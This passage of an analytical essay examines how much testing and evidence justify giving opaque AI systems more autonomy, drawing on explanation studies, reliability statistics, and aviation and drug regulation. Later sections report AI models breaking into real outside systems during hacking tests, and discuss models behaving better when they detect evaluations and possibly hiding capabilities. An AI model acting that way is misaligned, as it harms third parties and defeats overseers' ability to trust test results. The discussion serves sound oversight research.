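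This restricts the scan model more if people must deliberate about each patient. They probably must in the baby's case, because the parents' wishes and the baby's condition matter. For routine scans, the hospital could weigh missed tumours against unnecessary readings once, when it sets the policy, and review that choice regularly. Radiologists would still need to handle patients whose circumstances the policy didn't anticipate, such as the one whose referral letter mentions weight loss.

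### Whether running the model is enough

Shen goes further than Durán and Jongsma and claims that being able to run a model is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating trust in it, while interpretability is neither. Shen uses a ladder of access to argue this.

| Level | What a person can do | Questions the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | None |
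| 1 | Run the model to a limited extent | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing inside | How does it perform on any task and data? |
| 3 | Run the model at will and understand its workings | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

Shen defines an AI system as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers as part of the input. As in Jacovi and colleagues' account, people trust the system to keep a contract. Shen's contract consists of the data the system will receive, the tasks that measure its behaviour and a rule for deciding whether it has succeeded. The system's trustworthiness is the probability that it will succeed, given the available evidence.

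Someone who can run the system on any task and data can therefore gather the evidence needed, so level 2 is sufficient and level 3 is unnecessary. To show that interpretability alone isn't sufficient, Shen imagines a person who can see inside a model but can't run it. Programmers can check a short program by reading it, but they test complicated ones. Some questions about a program's behaviour can't be answered without running it.

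The answer depends largely on how trust and interpretability are defined. Shen requires every task in the contract to be a computable measure of behaviour. A patient's wish for the model to reach the right answer *for the right reasons* may not fit that requirement. Shen recognises that ethical principles are hard to express in this form and thinks people should work on defining them better. That may be good advice, but Shen's definition of trust already excludes some of the demands that lead people to ask for explanations. The field of AI also still has no formal definition of interpretability, according to *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*.

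The definition of level 2 is also generous, because a hospital may be free to run any scan through the model and still not have the scans that matter, such as those of next year's patients or of people with a rare disease. The hospital also can't test every possible image, since even a 16-by-16 grid of black and white squares has 2²⁵⁶ versions, or about 10⁷⁷. If the model fails only when a rare mark appears in one corner, the hospital could run it for years without finding out. Shen admits that reaching trust this way can take enormous effort and that people must sometimes infer how a model will behave on data they don't have.

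Insight into a model can shorten that work. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis finds that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce from the presence of spoons. Testers then know to check whether it fails on images that show only one of the two. Shen accepts that such insight helps and claims only that people could, in principle, manage without it.

The claim that running a model is *necessary* is weaker than the paper's subtitle suggests. Shen concedes that people can judge a simple model against a simple contract by reading the model. For example, they can judge a rule that flags every patient over 65 without running it. Running the model becomes necessary as models and contracts grow more complicated, and most systems that a hospital would buy are complicated enough to require it.

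The ladder is still useful when the hospital is buying a system. A vendor that allows 50 trial scans through a website is offering level 1 access. Shen's argument gives the hospital no reason to be satisfied with that, and the hospital could ask for level 2.

### When explanations mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether explanations could make people trust a model that they would reject if they saw how it worked. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. The students first said which of 37 facts about defendants a model should and shouldn't use. They unanimously rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

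Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. They trained and tested it on records of about 32,000 defendants, and it was right about 83% of the time. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show it directly to some students. For the others, they produced three explanations, also sets of rules, that imitated the model's predictions.

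In the main experiment, 41 students each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender shown? | Jail and court history shown? | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual model | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
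| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's predictions closely, but the two that hid race and gender led most students to trust the model. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, didn't prevent this. With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to ignore. Nothing happened to the students or to a defendant if the students were wrong, so by Jacovi and colleagues' standard the experiment didn't fully measure trust.

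Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model on every case and still mislead. For example, if two facts about each person always have the same value, an explanation can mention only the second and match every prediction of a model that uses the first. In the bail data, other facts about defendants were so closely correlated with race and gender that an explanation could leave those two out and lose little accuracy.

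The result supports Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations and partly supports von Eschenbach, since students who saw the real model were rarely fooled. But a black-box test could have exposed this model too. Someone able to run it freely could change only a defendant's recorded race and see whether the prediction changed. In a small follow-up, six students could ask for different explanations, for example by race or gender, and only one trusted the model. Being able to choose the questions seems to have protected them, although six students are too few to show how well.

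### The defence of post hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, and they cite a study in which such explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models. They argue that approximations can still help, because human experts' explanations also often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, and scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false.

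Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence is a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Some saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Radiologists with these maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who used the model without them, because they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Other studies have found no benefit or some harm, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the design.

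The two experiments concern different decisions. The radiologists used explanations while reading individual scans and could compare each map with the image. The law students used one explanation to decide whether to deploy a model and had nothing to compare it with. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly distinguish explanations of single outputs, which suit people who review every decision, from explanations of a whole model, which suit people who must approve it before it acts automatically.

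Explanations of individual marks are most useful at lower trust levels, where the model only gives advice and a radiologist reads each explanation. When the model closes cases alone, nobody reads them at the time. They could still help an investigator after a mistake, or a patient who wants to challenge a decision, but they can't prevent the mistake. A hospital that requires them for the highest trust level will therefore seldom use them. It would do better to ask what problems its tests might miss that an understanding of the whole model could reveal.

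Disagreements like the one over the shadow on a scan also look easier to manage on this view, because the hospital can ask a second radiologist. That takes time, and it works only while someone is looking at the scans.

### Looking inside large models

Most post hoc explanations infer a model's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic interpretability*, which Hatherley and colleagues call promising, instead studies the internal parts of a network and tests what they do by changing them. Researchers have found features inside large language models that correspond to recognisable concepts, and have changed the models' answers by strengthening or suppressing those features.

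In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps one of its Claude models took to answer questions. When the model added two numbers, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried.

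Such results weaken the premise that nobody can see how these systems reach their conclusions. They are also a reason not to accept a model's own account of its reasoning as an explanation. Researchers can test their explanations by altering a suspected mechanism and seeing whether the output changes, which is a better check than Lakkaraju and Bastani's students had.

Researchers who understand only part of how a model works can find faults much more easily than they can rule them out. Suppose they discovered that the scan model was using a label printed by portable machines as a sign that a patient was seriously ill. The hospital could lower the trust level at once, perhaps before any test had shown a problem. But if they examined a quarter of the model's behaviour and found nothing wrong, the hospital would have learned little about the rest. Durán and Jongsma's point about explanations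 applies here too, since the hospital needs evidence that the method finds faults when they exist. For now, this research is a useful addition to testing, but requiring that every output be explained in this way would exclude nearly all large models.

### Moving trust to institutions

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose governing opacity where nobody can remove it. Their framework, LoBOX (short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity and eXplainability"), has three stages:

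- *Reduce accidental opacity.* Developers remove the opacity that comes from poor design, missing documentation or secrecy.
- *Bound the rest.* Experts use approximate explanations to monitor the model and set limits on where people may use it.
- *Delegate trust to institutions.* Auditors, review boards and appeal procedures give people grounds for trust that the model itself can't provide.

Complaints, failures or audit findings can send a system back to an earlier stage. Explanations also differ by role, so a developer gets technical detail while a patient gets reasons in plain language and instructions for appealing.

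In one of their scenarios, a health agency uses a model to decide who sees a specialist first. The agency limits the model to non-emergency referrals and requires a person to review unusual results. The model gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease. An explanation tool suggests that the model erred because younger patients with similar test results in its training data often recovered without treatment. The doctor overrules the model, and an ethics board later reviews the case.

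In another scenario, banks use a model to approve loans, and the explanations for similar applicants are inconsistent. The regulator stops relying on the explanations and instead requires the banks to publish differences in approval rates between groups, let applicants appeal to an ombudsperson, and have each updated model recertified.

These scenarios illustrate the framework but don't test it, and Herrera and Calderón say it is not yet fully operational. The second stage also relies on the kind of explanation that misled the law students. The loan case is more persuasive because its safeguards would work even if every explanation were wrong. Von Eschenbach considers transparency necessary for trust but also turns to the system around the AI, so the two sides disagree more about their reasons than about what to do.

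The framework works less well when the institution is itself opaque. If an ethics board meets in private and publishes only its approvals, the hospital's patients can't examine the board's reasoning any more than they can examine the AI system's. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge that trust in institutions is low in many places, and suggest adding citizens' juries or panels of affected people. But a panel can judge only what it is allowed to see, and someone would have to check the panel too.

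An institution's opacity is easier to reduce than the scan model's, because most of it is what Herrera and Calderón call accidental. A board can publish its reasons, the errors it has reviewed and the models it has restricted. Outsiders can also judge the board by whether its decisions have held up, as Durán and Jongsma would judge an algorithm. A formal right of appeal is weak evidence by itself, because people may rarely use it, as the lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare alleges.

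If an institution won't disclose how it reviews models, its approval shouldn't raise the trust level much. A board that has reviewed 40 models without restricting any may have seen only good ones, or it may approve whatever it receives. A hospital that relies on the board can't tell which from the approvals alone.

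## How much testing each trust level needs

A hospital that can neither explain its scan model nor rely on a review board can still test the model by running it on scans with known diagnoses and counting the errors. Such a test can show, with a stated degree of confidence, that the error rate is below some limit on cases like the ones tested. It can't show that the model never fails or how it performs on other kinds of cases.

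### Counting failure-free cases

Let *p* again be the probability that an output is right, and assume that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* right outputs in a row is then *pⁿ*. A model that is right only 60% of the time would get six scans in a row right with probability 0.6⁶, or 0.047. A clean run of six is therefore fairly good evidence that a model does better than 60%. By the usual convention, *n* successes support a reliability above *p* at 95% confidence when

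*pⁿ* ≤ 0.05.

When *p* is close to 1, this gives a failure rate below roughly 3/*n*. The table applies the rule to the hospital's three thresholds, which came from its payoffs, and to a much stricter target. The last column gives the number of cases needed if one case fails.

| Step | *p* must exceed | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model for advice | 0.60 | 6 | 10 |
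| Let it act, with spot checks | 0.931 | 42 | 67 |
| Let it act alone | 0.990 | 299 | 473 |
| Fail less than once in 100,000 cases | 0.99999 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

For the higher levels, the number of clean cases needed is about three times the ratio of extra loss to extra gain. Letting the model act alone adds 100 times as much loss as gain, so it needs about 300 clean cases, or about 600 if the losses doubled.

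Only cases of the relevant kind count toward the required number. A clinic that wants to close cases when the AI marks a scan "normal" needs 299 scans with that mark. If half the scans are abnormal, the chest X-ray product from the Finnish test would mark about 18% of all scans "normal", so the clinic would have to run about 1,630 scans. Someone also has to establish the true diagnosis for each scan marked "normal", which may mean waiting to see whether the patient falls ill.

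A short test also rejects many good models. A model that is right 99.5% of the time is accurate enough to act alone given these payoffs, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. In a test of 2,000 cases, the hospital could accept up to 12 errors and still have 95% confidence that *p* exceeds 0.99, and the same model would pass about 79% of the time. Bad models can also pass by chance. If the hospital gave the 299-case test to 20 models that were each right exactly 99% of the time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one made no errors, so a vendor should have to disclose the tests its product failed.

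### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Engineers have long had to show much lower failure rates than a hospital needs for routine scans. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, by four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each level has one band of failure rates for functions that act only when needed and another for functions that run continuously. The table lists these bands and the failure-free record needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a function fails no more often than its level allows.

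| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

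The hospital's highest trust level starts at about the same failure rate as SIL 2. The comparison is loose, because a shutdown system's failure causes harm only when something else has already gone wrong, whereas the scan model is used on every patient.

The standard also recommends stricter development practices at each higher SIL, so a SIL is more than a measured failure rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) find it "astonishing" that the standard's users still don't agree on what following those practices shows about the finished system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

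*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the classic statement of that difficulty. Its best-known example is the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft cause fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds. But under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340 years for the whole fleet flying day and night.

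Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

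By 2011, cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator was faithful and whether the method for telling right results from wrong ones could be trusted. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the money available. When a requirement is out of reach, they saw three honest options: use the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, don't use it, or openly set a weaker requirement as a decision about acceptable risk.

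### Revising a level as results arrive

The zero-failure rule suits a single planned test, but a hospital's record keeps growing and will eventually include an error. *Bayes' rule* can account for each new output, right or wrong. The hospital first gives every possible value of *p* a weight, and these weights together are called the *prior*. After each output, it multiplies each value's weight by the probability of that result if the value were true, which is *p* for a right output and 1 − *p* for a wrong one. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

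With a uniform prior, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 starts with equal weight. After *s* right outputs and no wrong ones, the hospital's confidence that *p* exceeds 0.99 is

1 − 0.99^(*s*+1).

With one wrong output in the record, it is

1 − 0.99^(*s*+1) × [1 + 0.01(*s* + 1)].

| Record | Confidence that *p* exceeds 0.99 | Average estimate of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 1% | 0.500 |
| 100 right | 64% | 0.990 |
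| 299 right | 95% | 0.997 |
| 299 right, 1 wrong | 80% | 0.993 |
| 471 right, 1 wrong | 95% | 0.996 |

One error cuts the hospital's confidence from 95% to about 80%, and it takes 172 further successes to restore it. A hospital that required 95% would go back to spot checks for at least that many cases. It should adopt this rule before the first error, when nobody has a reason to explain the error away.

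Coleman's rule on its own would be less strict. Expected value depends only on the average estimate of *p*, which passes the threshold for acting alone after 100 clean cases. Waiting for 299 is extra caution, but it sacrifices little. If the model is right 99.5% of the time, keeping the spot checks for another 199 scans loses just under 100 units in total, which is less than the 130 lost when a model acting alone gives a single wrong output.

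The prior matters most when there are few results. A hospital that had seen similar products disappoint might start as if this one had already made an error, and would then need 471 clean cases instead of 299. A uniform prior is less neutral than it may look, because it treats a model that is always wrong as just as likely as one that is always right, which few buyers believe.

Testing more cases can't remove doubts about the test itself. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability, and treats their confidence in it formally. In the hospital's case, suppose there is a 5% chance that the diagnoses in the answer key are flawed in a way that hides errors, and that the model would then be right only 75% of the time.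 Even if an endless run without errors proved the model perfect whenever the key was sound, the average estimate of *p* could not rise above 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.75, or 0.9875. That is too low for the model to act alone, so the hospital would do better to spend its money on checking the key.

### Errors that come together

These calculations assume independent cases. If the hospital's 300 test scans come from 60 patients, and the model reads either all of a patient's scans correctly or none, the test has only 60 independent cases. A test with no errors then supports a *p* of about 0.951, which is enough for spot checks but not for acting alone. The same applies to scans from one machine, or to many slightly altered copies of one image.

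A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model's errors are random or always fall on the same questions. Suppose a model is right on 97% of single tries. If its errors are random, it will answer a typical question correctly four times in a row about 89% of the time. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will answer the other 97% correctly all four times. A hospital could catch many of the random errors by running the model twice and comparing the results, but this would never expose the errors it repeats every time.

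*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared how often AI models answer correctly on a single try with how often they do so consistently. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

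Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and its error rates don't apply to everyday work. The gap is still relevant to trust levels. An assistant that sorts a thousand similar forms a day has to get the same easy thing right every time, and a single-try score of 97% may mislead its owner about how often it will. For a hospital, it also matters that 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

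### Changed conditions

A system's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody could yet use tests in one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another.

A model's measured accuracy can become outdated when the mix of scans changes, as the hospital's portable machines illustrate. Suppose the model is right on 92% of the portable scans it marks "normal" and 99.65% of the other scans it marks "normal". If portable scans make up 2% of those marks, the overall figure is 99.5%. If a new ward raised that share to 20%, the overall figure would drop to about 98.1% even though accuracy on each type of scan stayed the same, and the model would no longer qualify to act alone.

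Continued checks can reveal a drop in accuracy. If radiologists reread ten randomly chosen "normal" scans a day and the model is right 99.5% of the time, they will find an error about every 20 days. If its accuracy falls to 95%, they will find one about every two days. When a model acts entirely alone, nobody learns which of its outputs were wrong. A hospital that grants the highest trust level therefore has good reason to keep rereading a small sample, even if the checks catch too few errors to justify the work on that basis alone.

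### Rare, severe errors

The payoffs used so far treat all wrong outputs as equally bad. In practice, most errors might involve old scars, while one in 50 might be a missed fast-growing tumour. A model that is right 99.5% of the time would then miss such a tumour in one scan out of 10,000. Showing that the true rate is lower than that would take about 30,000 randomly chosen scans.

The hospital can do much better by choosing which scans to test. If one scan in 100 contains a tumour of this kind, it can collect 299 scans known to contain one. If the system misses none of them, the result supports a miss rate below 1% among those patients, and so below one in 10,000 scans overall. This works only if the hospital knows how common the tumours are and if the collected ones resemble those it will see. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making explicit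 claims about a system, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For example, "misses fewer than 1% of fast-growing tumours" can be tested, while "safe for screening" is too vague to test.

Testers cannot collect examples of a failure that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and found three of the incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the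 same four incidents and no others as severe.

Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because most of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where this kind of break-in was much less likely or impossible. The higher rate is the better guide for someone about to give a model hacking tools and a possible route to the internet. At that rate, a test of 300 cases would have less than a 1% chance of producing an incident. The four incidents weren't independent, since they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

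### Updates and the old record

A vendor's update may replace the model that produced the record. Littlewood and Strigini found that most methods for predicting software reliability assumed that repairs worked. They warned that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining is even harder to judge, because training opacity hides what has changed.

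The strict policy is to repeat the testing on 299 new cases before the updated model may act alone. This is safe but takes a lot of work if updates arrive every month, and a hospital following it might delay an update that fixes a fault.

A milder policy is to keep part of the old evidence. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that its 299 clean cases still describe the model and a 10% chance that the update has lowered the model's accuracy to 98%. The hospital's confidence that *p* exceeds 0.99 then falls from 95% to about 86%, and restoring it takes about 80 clean cases on the new version. The 90% is hard to justify, because the vendor would like it to be high and, with an opaque model, the hospital has little to base it on except how earlier updates turned out.

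The hospital can get better evidence by running both versions on the same archived scans. If 20 marks out of 2,000 differ, radiologists need to read only those 20 to learn whether the update helped or hurt on that set. If none differ, the rate of changed marks on similar scans is probably below 0.15%, and most of the old version's record still applies to the new one. The comparison requires access to the old version, which a buyer can ask for in the contract.

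### Systems that behave differently when tested

A test is useful only if the system would behave the same way outside it. A scan model can fail to meet this condition without anything resembling intent, for example if the vendor trained it on the archived scans that the hospital later uses as a test. The hospital can avoid this by testing the model on new scans while radiologists still read all of them.

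Large language models are harder to test because they can detect signs that a situation is artificial, which is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, then 300 clean cases, or even 300,000, are evidence only of how it behaves in tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this concern in March about the safety evidence for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

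In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. To argue that it hasn't overlooked severe and pervasive misalignment, it uses four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Experience with earlier models has the same weakness as the hospital's old scans, because it carries a record over from one model to the next. The behavioural tests depend on the models not behaving differently when tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

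In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication.

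Limited capability can be a good reason to accept a system, because people don't need to know what a model would try to do if it couldn't succeed. But this reason gets weaker as models become more capable. A company that relies on it to give a model wide permissions has to measure each new model's abilities before giving it the same permissions, and has to consider whether the model could hide some of its abilities.

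Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Bayes' rule shows why that matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a method gives a reassuring verdict on 95% of safe models but also on 80% of dangerous ones. A reassuring verdict then lowers that estimate only to about 8.6%. If the method gave a reassuring verdict on only 5% of dangerous models, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

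## How trust levels become permissions

Even when a system tests well, a hospital board, a regulator or a government department has to decide how it may be used. Several of these bodies have written schemes that settle this in advance. Each scheme assigns a grade that carries requirements, such as extra testing, a senior official's approval or a person who must make the final decision. Most grades are autonomy levels or risk tiers, and few describe how well a system works.

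### Authority and criticality in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and aviation equipment in Europe. Its guidance sorts AI systems by how they share work with the *end user*, meaning the pilot, air traffic controller or other person who works with the system. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA separates the higher levels by how much authority the end user keeps, and defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information in the background. The table's examples for Levels 0, 1A and 3B are illustrations, and the rest come from the concept paper.

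| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Background sorting of sensor data |
| 1A | Helps a person take in or analyse information | Full | A prediction added to a controller's display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot can change |
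| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, while a person can check and override everything | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Takes some decisions fairly independently and shares tasks with a person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person steps in after an alert | Limited | A drone fleet whose supervisor can end one drone's flight |
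| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | A drone that nobody supervises |

The company applying for approval chooses the level and has to justify it. If a system performs several functions, the highest level applies, and a company in doubt should assume the higher one. The level also stays the same during a flight, even if a pilot uses an automatic landing system only for advice, because the level reflects the most that the system can do.

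An AI level doesn't measure how much damage a failure could do. A Level 1A display can be safety-critical if misleading information on it would cause pilots to fly into a mountain. EASA therefore also assigns an assurance level based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. For aircraft, it runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D. This level determines how much evidence the company must produce, so it is closer to a risk tier than to an assurance level in AI auditing, which describes the strength of evidence that already exists.

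The two grades together determine which of EASA's objectives apply. Some apply to every system, while others apply only from Level 1B, 2A or 2B upwards. At higher assurance levels, someone other than the person who did the work may have to verify it. With a higher grade, the company is also more likely to need a safeguard, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup system. If the company only partly meets the objectives on explainability and the training process, EASA lets such a safeguard make up for the shortfall, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. An opaque model can therefore gain approval with less explanation than EASA would otherwise want, if something else limits the harm it can do.

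The grades also exclude some uses altogether. EASA will at first reject machine learning in aircraft components at assurance levels A and B, and at the most critical levels in air traffic management, whatever the test results. EASA says this is because its experience is limited and there are no accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. It plans to revisit the limit.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation as proof that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds, which it finds missing from AI regulation. The contrast is fair for whole aircraft systems, such as those whose catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion hours, but weaker for software. EASA's concept paper notes that aviation authorities don't quantify the reliability of software as such. They rely on recognised development practices to make errors unlikely enough. These practices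 trace a program's behaviour back to written requirements, which is much harder to do for a model that learned its behaviour from data. AI regulators can copy aviation's practice of requiring more effort where failure is more dangerous, but aviation doesn't offer a ready-made failure rate for neural networks.

### When a tool needs no qualification

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA states that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". So a tool that an approved organisation uses in its work may need no *qualification*, the formal process of showing that it is fit for its job, if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

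A maintenance company might use an AI tool to look for cracks in X-ray images of engine parts. If an inspector examines every image before seeing the tool's marks, the company relies on the tool only as a second opinion and may not need to qualify it. If the inspector examines only the images the tool flags, the company relies on the tool for every image the tool doesn't flag, and should qualify it. The arrangement is harder to classify if the inspector examines every image but sees the tool's marks first. The inspector's check may not be independent, because an inspector who knows that the tool found nothing may look less carefully.

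The principle is consistent with Coleman's rule, under which a full check makes a less reliable tool worth using but reduces the time it saves. To keep those savings, a company has to gather evidence that the tool is reliable instead of checking everything. If it chooses the full check, it still needs some evidence that its inspectors catch what the tool misses.

### From guidance to aviation rules

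In November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice prepares companies for future requirements at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

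Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, quotes EASA on two limits in the proposal. The proposal initially caps how critical an AI system's function may be, and it bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Developers have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process. A model that learned on every flight would soon differ from the one somebody had tested, which would undermine any trust level.

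The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, this would rule out both a virtual co-pilot and an opaque crack detector, even if an inspector verifies every result from the detector. EASA instead asks for an explanation that suits the situation. The pilots' rule would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to judge how much explanation is enough. But it would give up the main advantage of trust levels, which let regulators treat a tool whose results are checked differently from one that acts.

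Most of the higher levels are still plans. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects the first at Level 3B in 2050. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that part of the technical groundwork, a joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, was still a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December.

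EASA nevertheless began work on Level 3 in June 2026, when it released a proposed third version of its concept paper. The new version also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). The paper is guidance, not law, and was open for consultation until 12 August.

An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ideas. One is *delegated oversight*, in which an independent system watches the AI in place of a person. The other, Coleman's rule, would let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure could be catastrophic. Safety assessments usually count only the harm from failures, but this rule would also count the gain from success. The weak point is the estimate of that gain, which would probably come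 from the company asking for the reduction. According to the post, an EASA board would judge each request.

### Evidence for AI in drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed that drug companies combine reliance and harm in a similar way. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not those used for drug discovery or routine office work. It defines *credibility* as trust, established by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for a particular *context of use*. The context of use is the model's specific role in answering a question, so it serves the same purpose as a target task.

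A company follows seven steps:

1. Define the question that it wants to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

In the third step, model risk depends on *model influence* (how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how much harm a wrong decision could do).

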